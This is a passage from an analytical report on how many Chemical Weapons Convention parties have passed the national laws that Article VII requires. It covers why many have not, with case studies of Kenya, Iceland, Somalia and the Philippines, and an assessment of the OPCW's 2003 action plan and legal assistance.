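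A count of countries gives Tuvalu the same weight as Nigeria, and many of the 63 are small states with little chemical trade. But the group also includes Kuwait, Venezuela and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which have partial laws. Libya and Syria, both former possessors of chemical weapons, have no legislation on record. After Syria's government changed in December 2024, the Secretariat contacted the new authorities about the country's obligations.

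The size of the gap also depends on which measure one counts. Some parties in the middle category have banned chemical weapons but have not regulated trade in the ingredients, for instance. These are the numbers of parties that had reported full coverage of each measure by July 2025:

| Measure | Parties with full coverage | Parties without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on chemical weapons for people and companies | 153 | 40 |
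| Penalties for breaking that ban | 150 | 43 |
| Legal basis for regulations | 142 | 51 |
| Specific prohibitions on scheduled chemicals | 140 | 53 |
| Reporting of Schedule 3 transfers | 134 | 59 |
| Criminal law that covers nationals abroad | 132 | 61 |
| All initial measures | 130 | 63 |

About 40 countries therefore lack the laws needed to prosecute someone for making a chemical weapon, and closer to 60 lack those needed to trace a shipment. The pattern was similar in 2005, when 102 parties had the basic prohibitions but only 67 could punish a company for failing to supply declarable data.

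### How fast the gap is closing

From 2013 to 2025 the number of parties with complete laws rose by 23, from 107 to 130, or about two a year. At that rate the remaining 63 would need another 33 years. The two most recent additions, the Philippines and Samoa, are consistent with that rate.

This calculation is not a forecast. The remaining countries may be harder cases than those that have already legislated. On the other hand, 59 of the 63 have told the OPCW that they have draft legislation, and a few of those drafts could pass in the same year. But a draft is weak evidence that a law will follow. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have dropped theirs and plan to start again, and Equatorial Guinea's draft is listed in an entry last updated in 2007.

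The OPCW's starting figure, 107 parties with laws covering all the initial measures in 2013, also conflicts with its separate figures for each measure. Those show that only 95 parties had a legal basis for regulations that year, with no partial cases, and only 98 had full rules for reporting transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals. On these figures, at most 95 parties could have had all the measures. The Secretariat probably rated some parties as complete on older information that did not answer every new question.

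If the starting point were 95, the pace would be about three a year, and 63 parties would need a little over twenty years. The 2025 figures don't have this problem, since every initial measure has at least 132 parties. The membership growth that distorted the earlier percentages has also stopped. The Convention still had 193 parties when the Conference opened its 31st session, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

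### How the Secretariat gets its figures

Each spring the Secretariat sends all parties a formal diplomatic note and asks them to fill in two tables, one for the initial measures and one for the additional measures. The Secretariat compares the answers with earlier ones, asks about anything that doesn't match and puts each party into one of the three categories. If a party does not reply, the Secretariat generally leaves that party's status unchanged.

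In 2025, 136 parties replied, down from a record 140 in 2024. Only 53 replied in each of 2014 and 2015, so the figures for those years depended heavily on old information. The parties with the least to report are the least likely to answer. Of the 27 with no legislation on record, nine replied in 2025, down from 14 of 29 the year before. The Secretariat hears from such countries in other ways too, and its list shows 2025 updates for several that did not answer the note, including Chad, Eritrea and Mozambique.

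Some of the parties with complete laws have gone much longer without reporting. The entries for Niue and Kiribati date from 2010, that for the Comoros from 2011 and that for Lesotho from 2012. All four entries predate the criteria the Secretariat now uses to rate these countries' laws as complete. The ratings may still be right, because a statute remains in force until repealed. But none of the four governments has confirmed the state of its laws to the OPCW for more than a decade, and their last updates came before the 2019 additions to Schedule 1.

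The texts of the laws would be a better check than a government's answers, and 159 parties have supplied some or all of theirs. At least seven of the 166 parties that report legislation have therefore shown the OPCW none of it. Even a complete text may not get a full review, because the Secretariat examines legislation clause by clause when a party asks, and it did so for six parties in the year to July 2025. In 2005 it scored parties on their own answers to two questionnaires and turned to the text only if those answers were missing.

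Self-reporting can also make the gap look larger than it is. Some national authorities have told the OPCW that they don't have a full overview of their country's relevant laws, because other ministries don't always inform them of changes. A country that the OPCW lists as having no legislation may have a penal code or customs law that covers part of what the Convention requires. Some governments have reported less complete laws than they did the year before, and a few corrected their answers after the Secretariat contacted them. The OPCW attributes this partly to poor record-keeping.

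Since 2020, parties have been able to report through an online platform that shows them their previous answers, and 40% of submissions in 2025 used it. Seeing those answers helps parties catch accidental contradictions but may also make it easier to repeat an old mistake.

The Gambia, a party since 1998, shows how a country's status can change between counts. It is not on the 2005 list of parties that had reported no measures, so the OPCW must have credited it with some. In 2025 it was among the 27 parties with no legislation. The OPCW probably accepted an administrative measure in the earlier count that would not qualify as legislation now.

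The OPCW's figures for 2013 show 177 parties with rules that enable them to make initial declarations of their industrial facilities. That number almost certainly counts something else, because only 142 parties had any legislation that year. It may have included parties that had filed a declaration without having such rules. By 2025 the figure had fallen to 159, with another eight parties partly covered. The fall of 18 more likely reflects better counting than the repeal of laws.

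Smaller errors appear elsewhere. According to the 2007 report, 35 parties designated an authority between the Conference's 2005 and 2006 sessions, but the totals for those years differ by only 25. In 2025 the OPCW named São Tomé and Príncipe as the only party to have supplied legal texts for the first time that year, yet the total had risen by two. Errors of this size do not change the overall picture, but they do mean that a change of one or two parties from one year to the next, the usual rate of progress, may be only a correction.

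The figure of 130 is therefore best understood as the number of parties that say they have complete laws and whose claim the Secretariat has accepted. The number that actually have complete laws could be several higher or lower. The figure for national authorities is more reliable because it directly counts the parties that have notified the OPCW of their authority.

### Offices and laws that exist only on paper

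A government's notification that it has named a national authority doesn't show what that authority can do. In 2005 the OPCW found that some national authorities were provisional, pending a decision on their structure and a law to establish them. Some could not carry out all their tasks because they lacked legal powers. The OPCW also found that naming a ministry as the contact point was generally not enough for full implementation.

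The 2005 count of 59 parties with complete laws included some that had not issued the detailed regulations needed to apply those laws in full. The present criteria have a similar weakness, because a party can meet one of the initial measures by having the power to make regulations, even if no ministry has used it.

A law that passed the 2005 test could also leave out parts of the Convention. About 90% of the parties with legislation said that it banned all the main activities, such as producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. But only 33% expressly prohibited the use of riot-control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare, which the Convention also forbids. Only five parties had confirmed that their law covered members of their own armed forces and police. For the rest, the Secretariat assumed that the Convention bound them directly as agents of the state.

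### Evidence of laws in use

Finding out whether officials apply a law requires looking at what happens in the country, which the OPCW did in two ways in the early 2000s. The first was to compare the two sides of each trade in scheduled chemicals. Sixty parties reported transfers for 2004, and in about half the cases only one of the two countries had declared the transfer. When both had declared it, their figures differed by 20% or more a third of the time. The OPCW reported no improvement since 2001, although the number of parties with reported measures had nearly doubled in that time.

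Harmless mismatches can hardly explain missing declarations in half of all cases. The OPCW concluded that some parties did not appear to control transfers at all. Some of these parties had no legal power to do so.

For the second check, the Secretariat searched public sources for chemical plants that governments might have failed to declare and sent reports to 97 parties. By October 2005, 72 had declared plants for the first time, declared additional ones or explained that the plants did not need a declaration. The other 25 were still reviewing the information, and the Secretariat thought it very likely that 12 of those would have to declare plants for the first time. This is a stronger test than a questionnaire because the evidence comes from outside the government concerned. It also works in countries whose national authority has never asked companies about their plants.

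Prosecutions would be further evidence, but the OPCW's overview has no indicator for them. American prosecutors used their country's statute against Carol Anne Bond, though the Supreme Court reversed her conviction. Totals would be hard to interpret because few people try to make chemical weapons, and prosecutors may prefer to charge those who do with murder or terrorism. A country with a sound law could therefore go decades without a prosecution under it.

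Records of routine administration provide evidence that a completed OPCW questionnaire cannot. For example, the licences and company returns in the yearly report by the United Kingdom's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero show that officials regularly use their powers.

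## Why do countries that joined not pass the required laws?

The best-known explanation for failures of this kind is the managerial view, which the American scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out in their article *On Compliance* (1993) and their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they join and that deliberate cheating is rare. They traced most breaches to unclear treaty language, governments' lack of means to do what they promised, and the time that large social or economic changes take. They concluded that treaty bodies should rely mainly on clarification, help and persuasion. Supporters of the rival enforcement view argue that demanding treaties need penalties.

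The managerial view seems to explain only part of the Article VII gap. It fits in that a government with no chemical weapons programme gains little by not passing the law, apart from the effort it saves. But two of the causes the view proposes, ambiguity and delay, explain less of the gap than they once did, and the third, incapacity, explains only part of the rest.

### Ambiguity and delay

For years, the phrase "necessary measures" in Article VII was vague enough that a government could believe in good faith, but wrongly, that its penal code and customs act already covered everything the convention required. Some governments may still believe this, which would help explain why 36 parties had reported only partial laws by July 2025.

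Vague wording is a weaker explanation for why some countries have no law at all. Governments have had a model law since 1996, and the initial measures removed most of the remaining ambiguity in 2013. If ambiguity had been the main obstacle, countries should then have passed laws faster, but the available figures suggest that they passed them more slowly.

Lack of time no longer explains why some parties have no legislation, though it was a reasonable excuse in the early years, when even the United States could not get its rules ready on schedule. By July 2025, all 27 parties with none on record had belonged to the Convention for more than eleven years. According to the OPCW, Equatorial Guinea, Eswatini, Kenya, Niger and Papua New Guinea had been parties since the day it entered into force. Angola and Myanmar, which joined only in 2015, already had partial laws.

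### Rich countries without laws and poor countries with them

A shortage of money and staff could be the main reason that nearly all Western parties have complete laws and fewer than half of African parties do, but many countries don't fit this explanation. Burundi, Liberia and Madagascar are among the world's poorest countries, yet all have reported complete laws. So has Niue, which has fewer than 2,000 inhabitants. Among richer countries, Kuwait, Bahrain and Brunei have reported only partial laws, and the Bahamas has reported none.

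Four small Caribbean island states, all with parliaments and legal systems modelled on Britain's, offer a closer comparison. Grenada and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines have complete laws, while Barbados and the Bahamas have none on record despite being richer, so wealth did not decide the outcome here. Barbados and the Bahamas joined the Convention a few years later than the other two, but by 2025 both had been parties for at least 16 years.

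Four countries are too few to show why parties in general fail to pass the required laws. A proper statistical test would compare all 193 parties and separate the effects of income, population, chemical trade, legal system, war and date of joining. Even that test could exaggerate the importance of capacity, because the OPCW's data are self-reported and a well-organised government is more likely both to pass a law and to report it.

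### The reasons governments give

In 2005 and 2025, the OPCW published lists of reasons for the delays. The 2025 list shows roughly how common each reason is, but includes no numbers.

| Reason in 2025 | How common, according to the OPCW | Nearest reason in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Other issues seem more pressing | "Some countries" | Bills competed for time in parliament |
| Elections bring in politicians who don't know the subject | "Some countries" | Elections caused setbacks, and some bills had to start again |
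| Ministries and others disagree, fail to coordinate or don't know how to proceed | "Other countries" | Governments first had to inform those involved and win their support |
| Staff leave and nobody keeps proper records | "Several countries" | Staff and money were short |
| Nobody has the expertise to draft the law | "A few countries" | Drafters lacked experience or time |

The 2005 list also included wars and economic trouble. Otherwise the two lists are much alike, despite the twenty years of workshops and legal advice between them.

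Only the last reason in the table is purely a lack of legal skill. The others concern the work of getting a law passed. The OPCW expects the national authority to have a bill drafted, consult the ministries, answer questions and get the bill onto the legislative agenda. If an official in a very small authority moves to another post, the ministry can lose the files and the only person pushing for the law. After an election, the remaining staff must explain the Convention to a new minister and perhaps a new parliament.

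The officials who give these reasons have to explain a delay to an international body, and they may find it easier to cite an election or a staff shortage than to admit that their government doesn't care much about the law. Many still admit that their government has other priorities, which makes that reason more credible than the rest.

### Drafts that never become law

Of the 27 parties with no legislation in July 2025, all but Eritrea and Papua New Guinea had told the OPCW that they had a draft. In October 2005, according to the OPCW, 47 of the 69 parties that had reported no measures had prepared a draft. The share with a draft rose from 68% to 93%. Most of the 69 passed some legislation over that period, but the parties still without any are now more likely to be stuck after drafting than before it.

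Some governments say that their bills will soon reach parliament. Others admit that theirs have been stalled for years.

A country can have a draft law and still lack the legal skill it needs. An official can adapt a model law in a few weeks without settling which ministry will issue licences, who will pay for inspections or how the new crimes fit the penal code. Drafts also go out of date. A bill written before the 2019 additions to Schedule 1 may need a new list of chemicals, and one that names a ministry may need rewriting after a government reorganisation. Some parties have asked the Secretariat for help with a new or updated text, so a country that failed to pass one draft can later appear to lack drafting skill.

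### Kenya

Kenya has been a party to the convention since 1997 and has had a draft law for at least a decade. James Macharia, health secretary from 2013 to 2015, said in The Standard's *Kenya drafts law to regulate chemical imports* that the country already had a draft and was on the right track.

In November 2017 Kenya's representative told the OPCW's Conference that the country had not yet brought the Convention into its own law (Sumbeiywo, 2017, in *Statement by Ms. Rose Sumbeiywo*). She asked for help in informing "critical decision makers", rather than for someone to write a bill, so that Kenya could simplify and speed up the process.

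Kenya's constitution makes ratified treaties part of national law, and various statutes cover parts of the subject. Its ambassador called these laws "inadequate for robust national implementation" in November 2022, a month after a joint review of the legislation with the Secretariat (Shava, 2022, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Margaret W. N. Shava*). By May 2023 the government had two bills (Shava, 2023, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Margaret Wambui Ngugi Shava*). The cabinet had approved the Strategic Goods Control Bill, which was waiting for parliament. The Government Chemist Authority Bill, meant to cover the rest of the Convention, still needed public consultation and cabinet approval.

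Kenya then received more help. Officials from India's national authority visited in June 2024, and Kenyan officials went to India that September, according to the OPCW's *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). In May 2025 a senior official told senators and others that the strategic goods bill was the result of more than a decade of work, according to The Star's *Kenya to safeguard national security through proposed Strategic Goods Bill 2025* (2025). A year later the bill, now called the Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026, was still a proposal, according to Radio Generation's *New Bill proposes tough penalties for illegal trade in sensitive technologies*.

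The bill's breadth may have contributed to the delay. It covers goods that could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and it would create a central committee to grant licences, keep a control list and inspect users. A single statute for all three types of weapon saves parliamentary time if it passes, but it needs agreement among more ministries and regulators, and a dispute about nuclear goods can delay the chemical rules. Even if this bill passed, Kenya would still need the second bill, or something like it, to carry out the whole Convention.

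Lack of legal skill cannot explain much of this delay, because Kenya produced a bill that its cabinet approved. Poor coordination and low priority are better explanations, though the three statements by Kenyan diplomats do not explain why the bill stalled after 2023. Elections may also have contributed, but the statements do not mention them.

### Iceland and Somalia

Iceland has also been a party since 1997. It answers the Secretariat's questions, and in the year to July 2025 it submitted more legal texts. Yet its legislation covers only some of the initial measures, and a draft to cover the rest is still under consideration.

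Iceland could almost certainly pass the provisions its laws still lack if its government wanted to spend the time. It is a stable, wealthy country with a long-established legislature and a professional civil service. Its government is small, and the same few officials probably handle many treaties, but Liechtenstein and Monaco have complete laws with far fewer people. The OPCW attributes the remaining gaps in the Western group to the difficulty of prioritizing this legislation.

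Somalia, at the other extreme, joined in 2013 after more than two decades of civil war. The OPCW's *Somalia Joins Chemical Weapons Convention* (2013) noted that the country could now get help drafting and enacting its law. Twelve years later, Somalia had neither a law nor a national authority.

Appointing an authority costs little, so money is unlikely to be Somalia's whole problem. Somalis attend OPCW training, so some part of the government is in contact with the organization. But a government also has to agree on who will speak for the whole country and be able to keep that office running. Both have been difficult in Somalia for reasons unrelated to chemical weapons, and the managerial view fits this case better than any other discussed here. War mostly prevents governments from passing new laws and leaves existing ones in place. Yemen and Sudan, for example, remain on the OPCW's list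 of parties with complete laws despite their civil wars.

### How the Philippines finally passed its law

The Philippines took 28 years to implement the convention and lacked a complete law for most of that time. Its records show fairly clearly that a good part of the delay came from a bill stalling in Congress. The Senate approved the bill in 2014 and sent it to the House of Representatives, which did not enact it (Estrada, 2024, *An Act Prohibiting the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons*). Unpassed bills lapse when a Philippine Congress ends, so supporters had to start again.

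Senator Jinggoy Estrada introduced a similar bill in July 2024. As chair of the Senate's defence committee, he later urged his colleagues not to delay a measure that was "almost three decades behind", according to PTV News' *Passage of Senate bill banning chemical weapons pushed*. The president signed the Chemical Weapons Prohibition Act on 15 April 2025. The Philippines (2025) told the OPCW's Council that the law had taken decades of effort.

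So a workable text existed at least eleven years before the law did. The Senate had already had the skill and time to approve it once, and when a well-placed sponsor took it up again, the remaining work took less than a year. The sources don't explain why the House let the first bill lapse, and the House may have had objections that the later version met. Even so, it is hard to blame the delay after 2014 on a shortage of drafters.

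The final steps were even faster in the Marshall Islands, a party since 2004. Three members of its parliament visited the OPCW in July 2025 to discuss a draft law, and the country adopted the law in September, according to the OPCW (2026). The bill was already in its final stages when they visited, so the visit alone does not explain its adoption. By March 2026 the number of parties with complete laws had risen by one to 131, and the number with none had fallen by one to 26.

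### Does a country without a chemical industry need a law?

Governments sometimes doubt that they need the law. At a conference for African parties in April 2025, the Secretariat used role-play exercises to help delegates answer what the OPCW called "misconceptions" about the need for it.

A country with no chemical plants may understandably doubt that it needs these laws. It has nothing for inspectors to visit and perhaps only a few imports to report. The chance that somebody will make a nerve agent there in any given year is tiny, and if it happened, the police could use the laws on murder, poisoning or explosives. A small parliament can pass only a limited number of bills a year, and its members may reasonably think that a bill on hospitals or flood defences would save more lives.

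Legally, this argument fails, because the initial measures apply to every party.

Trade, transit and terrorism give even countries with no chemical plants practical reasons to pass the laws. Such a country may import chemicals without recording them, or lie on a shipping route. Kenya's ambassador told the OPCW in 2023 that her country, as a regional port of entry, faced risks from trafficking and from the mishandling of toxic chemicals in transit. She added that Kenya had suffered attacks and incidents, some of them fatal, involving chemical materials (Shava).

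The OPCW wants every party to have effective penal laws because of the risk of terrorism. A group can buy ingredients for a chemical weapon in one country, mix them in a second and attack a third, and it may choose countries where the first steps are legal. OPCW investigators have found that the Islamic State used chemical weapons in Syria.

These replies support some measures more strongly than others. A basic ban that carries penalties and covers nationals abroad costs little to run and may matter in any country. The case for collecting import data is much stronger for Kenya, with its port at Mombasa, than for Tuvalu. The Convention requires both measures from every member because a country's trade can change and exemptions would create places to avoid the rules.

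The argument persists despite these replies because much of the benefit of Tuvalu's law would go to other countries, whose shipments would be easier to trace and whose suspects would be easier to prosecute. Tuvalu would bear the whole burden of passing it. A government can accept every reason for the law and still put it below bills that help its own voters. Kenya's bill has still not passed even though the country's own diplomats have made the case for it, which suggests that the problem is not ignorance.

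### How much is incapacity, and how much is priority?

In July 2025, 63 parties had incomplete or missing laws. At least seven of them are wealthy countries (Andorra, the Bahamas, Bahrain, Brunei, Iceland, Kuwait and San Marino) that are unlikely to have lacked the capacity to pass the laws. Perhaps ten others, including Afghanistan, Haiti, Libya, Somalia and Syria, have been through war or a breakdown of government that would delay almost any legislation. For the remaining countries, which number more than 40 and are mostly poor or small, it is hard to tell whether a lack of capacity is the cause.

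Lack of capacity and low priority are hard to tell apart, partly because scarcity itself lowers a treaty's priority. *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation* (Spence 2005) describes a 2003 OPCW paper on why some states had not yet joined the Convention. According to that paper, small states lacked staff and money or found the parliamentary steps too difficult, and in parts of Africa, AIDS, drought and debt were more urgent than chemical weapons. Many of those states joined over the next few years, but joining did not give them more staff or make their other problems less urgent. If a justice ministry with four drafters and forty bills leaves the chemical weapons bill until last, the delay reflects both its priorities and its lack of drafters.

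The available evidence suggests that inability to write the law now explains only a small part of the gap. The OPCW reports this problem in only a few countries, and nearly all the parties without a law have had a draft. Low priority probably explains more, especially in middle-income and wealthy countries. Weak administration comes between the two. It seldom makes a law impossible, but the bill then needs a determined sponsor for several years, which a low-priority bill rarely has.

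This only partly supports Chayes and Chayes. They were right that few of these governments seem to be evading the Convention on purpose, but their three sources of noncompliance do little to explain a government that understands its duty, can carry it out and keeps putting it off.

Better records could help researchers distinguish between the causes. The OPCW publishes whether a draft exists, but not when officials finished it, when the cabinet approved it or when parliament first debated it. With those dates, researchers could see whether bills spend most of their time being drafted, being discussed between ministries or waiting for parliament. Records of what else each parliament passed in the same years would also help. If a parliament passed other technical laws to carry out treaties, a general lack of capacity would be a poor explanation for its failure to pass this one.

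Legal help provides another test of whether the main obstacle is incapacity or low priority. Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that help tailored to each legal system is among the most effective ways to speed up progress. Most of them work for VERTIC, an organisation that advises governments on such laws, so they know the work well but have an interest in recommending it. If incapacity is the main obstacle, countries that receive this help should pass their laws sooner than similar countries that do not. Many will instead accept the help, produce a better draft and delay passing it if the main obstacle is low priority.

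## What did the OPCW's action plan and assistance achieve?

In October 2003 the Conference gave parties two years to name a national authority and pass implementing laws, and told the Secretariat to help any that asked. By the deadline 107 parties had received help, but the number with complete laws had risen only from 51 to 59. Parties made more progress on naming national authorities, and a year after the deadline only nine lacked one. The Secretariat still offers legal help, though there is little evidence that parties that receive it pass laws more often than those that do not.

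### The action plan of October 2003

The plan came out of the First Review Conference, a special session in The Hague in April and May 2003 where the parties reviewed the whole Convention. According to Spence, a researcher based at the OPCW who followed the process, the parties asked every government without the required laws to report its progress, its problems and the help it needed by the next yearly Conference. They agreed to draw up the plan at that Conference. They also called for a second plan, to bring the remaining states into the Convention.

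The Conference adopted the first plan on 24 October 2003 as decision C-8/DEC.16, the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003). Parties that had not yet done so were to take three steps:

- designate a national authority and notify the Secretariat as soon as possible;
- enact the necessary legislation, including penal legislation, or adopt the necessary administrative measures, by the Conference of November 2005;
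- send the Secretariat the full text of their laws or, in monist countries, details of the measures they had taken.

Each government was to set its own dates for the steps in between. The Conference also urged parties to review their rules on trade in chemicals, a separate duty under Article XI.

The deadline did not legally extend the time parties had to comply. The Conference set it "without prejudice to the timelines set by the Convention", under which each party's duties had applied since the day it joined. A government that passed its law in October 2005 would therefore meet the plan's target but still be years late under the treaty.

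In return, the Secretariat had to find out what was holding parties back and give technical support to any that requested it. Governments that needed help or could provide it were to tell the Secretariat by 1 March 2004 if possible. The Conference also encouraged parties to advise each other on drafting. It created no separate fund, so the Secretariat had to rely on its approved budget and voluntary contributions from governments.

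Under the action plan, the Secretariat would report to every second session of the Council from March 2004, and to the Conference at the end of that year. The Conference would review the position in November 2005 and decide on "any appropriate measures to be taken, if necessary" to ensure compliance, but the plan did not say what those measures might be.

### A slow start and a rush before the deadline

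Governments were slow to respond. According to Spence, the Director-General reported in March 2004 that only a few had formally answered the plan's requests and that offers of help were scarce. By the end of October, about halfway to the deadline, 46 parties had told the Secretariat what steps or dates they had set, but most of the answers were too vague for the Secretariat to plan visits.

The Secretariat also had trouble keeping up. In June 2004 the Director-General said there was enough money to help every party that made a formal request that year, but by October the Secretariat could not take on any more work until 2005. It described the lack of capacity for follow-up as its largest problem. Its lawyers could hold a workshop in a capital, but they could not keep returning to check on the draft legislation.

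The Conference responded with a further decision on 30 November 2004. It asked the Secretariat to report to the Council before each session on which parties had requested or offered help and what had happened since. These reports made it easier for diplomats to notice unanswered requests.

The Secretariat then became much more active. It made 22 visits to parties in 2004 and 41 in the first nine and a half months of 2005, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Plan of Action* (2005). By October 2005 it had proposed or commented on 152 draft laws from 92 parties since the Convention began, up from 65 a year earlier. Several of these drafts were successive versions of the same bill.

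The approaching deadline probably explains part of this rush, but most of the drafts could not become law in time. In many countries the cabinet has to approve a bill before drafting begins. Other ministries and sometimes the public then comment on the draft, the cabinet considers it again, and parliament has to find time to debate it. A government that began in early 2005 had little chance of finishing by November.

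### How the later decisions softened

When the Conference met in November 2005, 69 parties had still reported no measures. The Conference did not penalise them, but on 11 November it adopted a follow-up decision that urged each party without an authority or a complete law to tell the OPCW what it was doing to fix this. According to the OPCW, 101 of the 105 parties without complete laws had supplied this information by August 2007.

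The Conference extended the follow-up in December 2006. The Director-General then wrote to every party to offer help, and senior officials asked the ambassadors of seven parties whether they could meet the objectives. Such personal contact may matter more than another resolution. The OPCW found in 2005 that implementing laws received more political attention in some countries after other governments or the Director-General had raised the matter.

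The wording changed over the next few years. In 2003 the Conference had called it "imperative" that parties act by a fixed date. It still presented its 2005 and 2006 decisions as follow-up to the plan, but the plan was no longer in the title of the next one, the OPCW's *Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2007). The Conference adopted another decision in December 2008 and, a year later, decision C-14/DEC.12, the OPCW's *On National Implementation Measures of Article VII Obligations* (2009).

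In 2009 the Conference strongly reaffirmed the duty to legislate, according to the OPCW, but it asked parties to report their progress "on an ongoing basis, as appropriate". Parties that wanted help were to accept it if they considered that appropriate. The Secretariat would publish an annual status report, and the Council could add recommendations when forwarding the report to the Conference. The OPCW's summary of the decision includes no new deadline for parties to have their laws in place.

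The yearly report has kept attention on Article VII, and it lists every party by name, so each government's record is visible. Article VII was still on the Council's agenda in July 2025, when the Secretariat and a facilitator, the diplomat who leads informal talks on the subject, gave briefings (OPCW, 2025). But there is no deadline, so a government that has not met its Article VII obligations for 27 years can go another year with no consequence except the same entry in the next report.

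### How the Secretariat helps

The most intensive form of help is the technical assistance visit. Secretariat staff travel to the country, run a workshop for the ministries and companies concerned, work on the draft and meet senior officials. One purpose is to bring customs, the justice ministry and the chemical industry together, often for the first time. In its 2005 report, the OPCW counted 65 parties that had received support on site. It also gave 65 as the number of visits, and its yearly figures add up to 66, so the true number of parties may be slightly lower. Other governments, including the United States, made 11 more visits with the Secretariat's support.

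Model texts cost much less to provide and save drafters a great deal of work. Spence wrote the Secretariat's National Legislation Implementation Kit, which the OPCW published in its six official languages. The Secretariat later added model provisions for countries that put the offences into their penal code, a model decree for setting up a national authority, and model regulations.

Governments can also send the Secretariat a draft for comment. During the plan, 79 parties received comments or direct drafting help from the Secretariat or its Network of Legal Experts, a group of lawyers it could call on. The OPCW reported that governments accepted a large share of these comments. Its advisers found that officials readily understood why they needed to ban chemical weapons, but fewer understood why they also needed rules on trade and reporting, or how to apply them. This helps explain why reporting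 rules have lagged behind criminal prohibitions.

The Secretariat now also holds national legislative review forums, at which its lawyers go through the written comments with officials from the country concerned and agree on the next steps. It held two in the year to July 2025, for São Tomé and Príncipe and for Namibia, according to the OPCW. Both countries' laws covered only some of the initial measures.

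When a country's bill is nearly finished, the Secretariat can bring its officials and politicians to The Hague through the Influential Visitors Programme. They tour the headquarters and the OPCW's chemistry centre and ask staff their remaining questions. The Marshall Islands delegation of July 2025 was only the seventh group to take part. Its members presented a timetable for their bill and promised to see it through.

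The Secretariat also pairs experienced national authorities with ones that want advice, and the two sides visit each other. In its latest reporting period, the OPCW lists exchanges between India and Kenya, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, and the United States and Guatemala. Kenya had no implementing law on record and Guatemala had a partial one, but Sri Lanka's was already complete. An authority like Sri Lanka's can still learn how another country handles inspections, declarations or trade controls, so counting new laws would miss much of the programme's purpose.

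Regional conferences reach more countries at once. One in April 2025 brought together 23 of the African parties without complete laws, and delegates practised arguing for such laws. The Secretariat planned similar meetings for Asia in 2025 and for Latin America and the Caribbean in 2026.

Much of the newer help aims to win support from ministers and members of parliament, which fits the reasons governments now give for their delays. The Secretariat had already started working with parliamentarians under the 2003 plan, partly through the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments. But the Secretariat has no influence over when a parliament votes, as the OPCW acknowledged in 2005.

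Staff turnover is another obstacle. The Secretariat had hoped to move from basic training to maintaining expertise as more authorities gained experience. But so many trained officials left for other jobs that it had to keep teaching the basics, and it began to invest in electronic training materials that new officials could use on their own.

### Who pays for the help

The OPCW's regular budget covers part of the cost, and governments contribute the rest in money or staff. Under the 2003 plan, 15 parties named experts willing to join visits. France ran two training courses for the staff of national authorities and Portugal ran one. Romania and the United States jointly developed a package of training materials.

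The European Union, a regular donor, paid for specific projects under the plan and continued to support the OPCW afterwards, for example through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2009/569/CFSP* (2009) and *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/259* (2015). Both decisions support the OPCW's activities in general terms, so their totals are a poor guide to what was spent on legislation. In *Council Decision 2012/712/CFSP* (2012), the EU's member governments backed "a targeted and tailor-made approach" to parties that had not adequately implemented the Convention. They cited their own funding decisions as an example of the help needed.

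VERTIC, whose staff have argued for tailored legal help, advises governments independently of the OPCW. Its guide for new parties, *National Implementation Measures*, covers their duties under Articles VI and VII. Some governments may find it easier to discuss gaps in their laws with an outside adviser than with the OPCW, which publishes their status.

In its 2005 evaluation, the OPCW called written comments and regional workshops cost-effective, but it gave no figures for what they cost or how many laws resulted, so it is hard to say whether the money was well spent. Value for money matters more when funds are short, because inspections and legal help both draw on the regular budget. In 2026, the United Kingdom called for a return to 241 industry inspections a year, which would leave less money for visits and workshops unless parties paid more or made savings elsewhere.

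### Did the plan speed things up?

If the plan worked, more parties should have passed laws after October 2003 than before. The table shows the net increase in each period, calculated from the OPCW's counts.

| Period | Parties reporting any measures | Parties with complete laws | Parties with a national authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 to October 2003, before the plan | +24 | +12 | not given |
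| October 2003 to November 2004 | +2 | +1 | +10 |
| November 2004 to October 2005 | +9 | +7 | +11 |
| October 2005 to late 2006, after the deadline | +7 | +13 | +25 |
| Late 2006 to August 2007 | +8 | +5 | +1 |

The largest increase in reported measures came in the year before the plan, so the plan did not cause it. Much of that increase may not have come from new laws. In September 2002 the Secretariat had sent every party a questionnaire about its penal legislation, and in May 2003 the Review Conference asked governments to report on their progress. Some of the 24 parties had probably had laws for years and only then told the OPCW about them. If so, the governments that remained when the plan began were the harder cases, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the plan.

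The number of complete laws followed a different pattern, rising by eight during the two years of the plan, by 13 in the year after it, and by five in the following ten months. The larger rise after the plan ended fits the time that parliaments need, since many of the bills the Secretariat commented on in 2005 could not have passed before 2006.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 may also explain the later gains. It was adopted in April 2004, six months into the plan, and obliged all UN members to pass similar laws. Spence writes that it boosted the OPCW's efforts. A government that passed a chemical weapons law in 2006 may have been responding to the resolution, the plan or both, and we cannot tell which from the totals. There is also no comparison group, because the plan applied to every party at the same time.

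The evidence is stronger for national authorities. In October 2005, 27 parties lacked one, and by late 2006 only nine did. Twelve of the 27 had joined after the plan began and might have named an authority soon anyway. But even if all 12 named one, at least six of the 15 older members must have done so too, after years without one. Naming an authority takes so little work that a letter from the Director-General or a question from another ambassador may be enough to prompt it.

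The plan may also have persuaded governments to share more of their existing legislation with the OPCW. The number of parties that had supplied the text of their laws rose from 62 in October 2003 to 83 two years later and 103 by August 2007, according to the OPCW and its 2007 report. That number grew faster than the number of parties reporting any measures.

### Parties with and without drafting help

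The OPCW's lists of countries allow a rough test of whether legal help leads to laws. Of the 69 parties that had reported no measures by October 2005, the OPCW lists 40 as having received comments on a draft or help with drafting since the plan began. The table compares where those 40 and the 29 not listed stood in July 2025, according to the OPCW.

| Status in July 2025 | 40 parties with drafting help | 29 parties without it |
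|---|---|---|
| Laws cover all initial measures | 19 (48%) | 13 (45%) |
| Laws cover some initial measures | 9 (23%) | 8 (28%) |
| No legislation on record | 12 (30%) | 8 (28%) |

The 29 include Serbia and Montenegro, then a single party. Both successor states now have complete laws.

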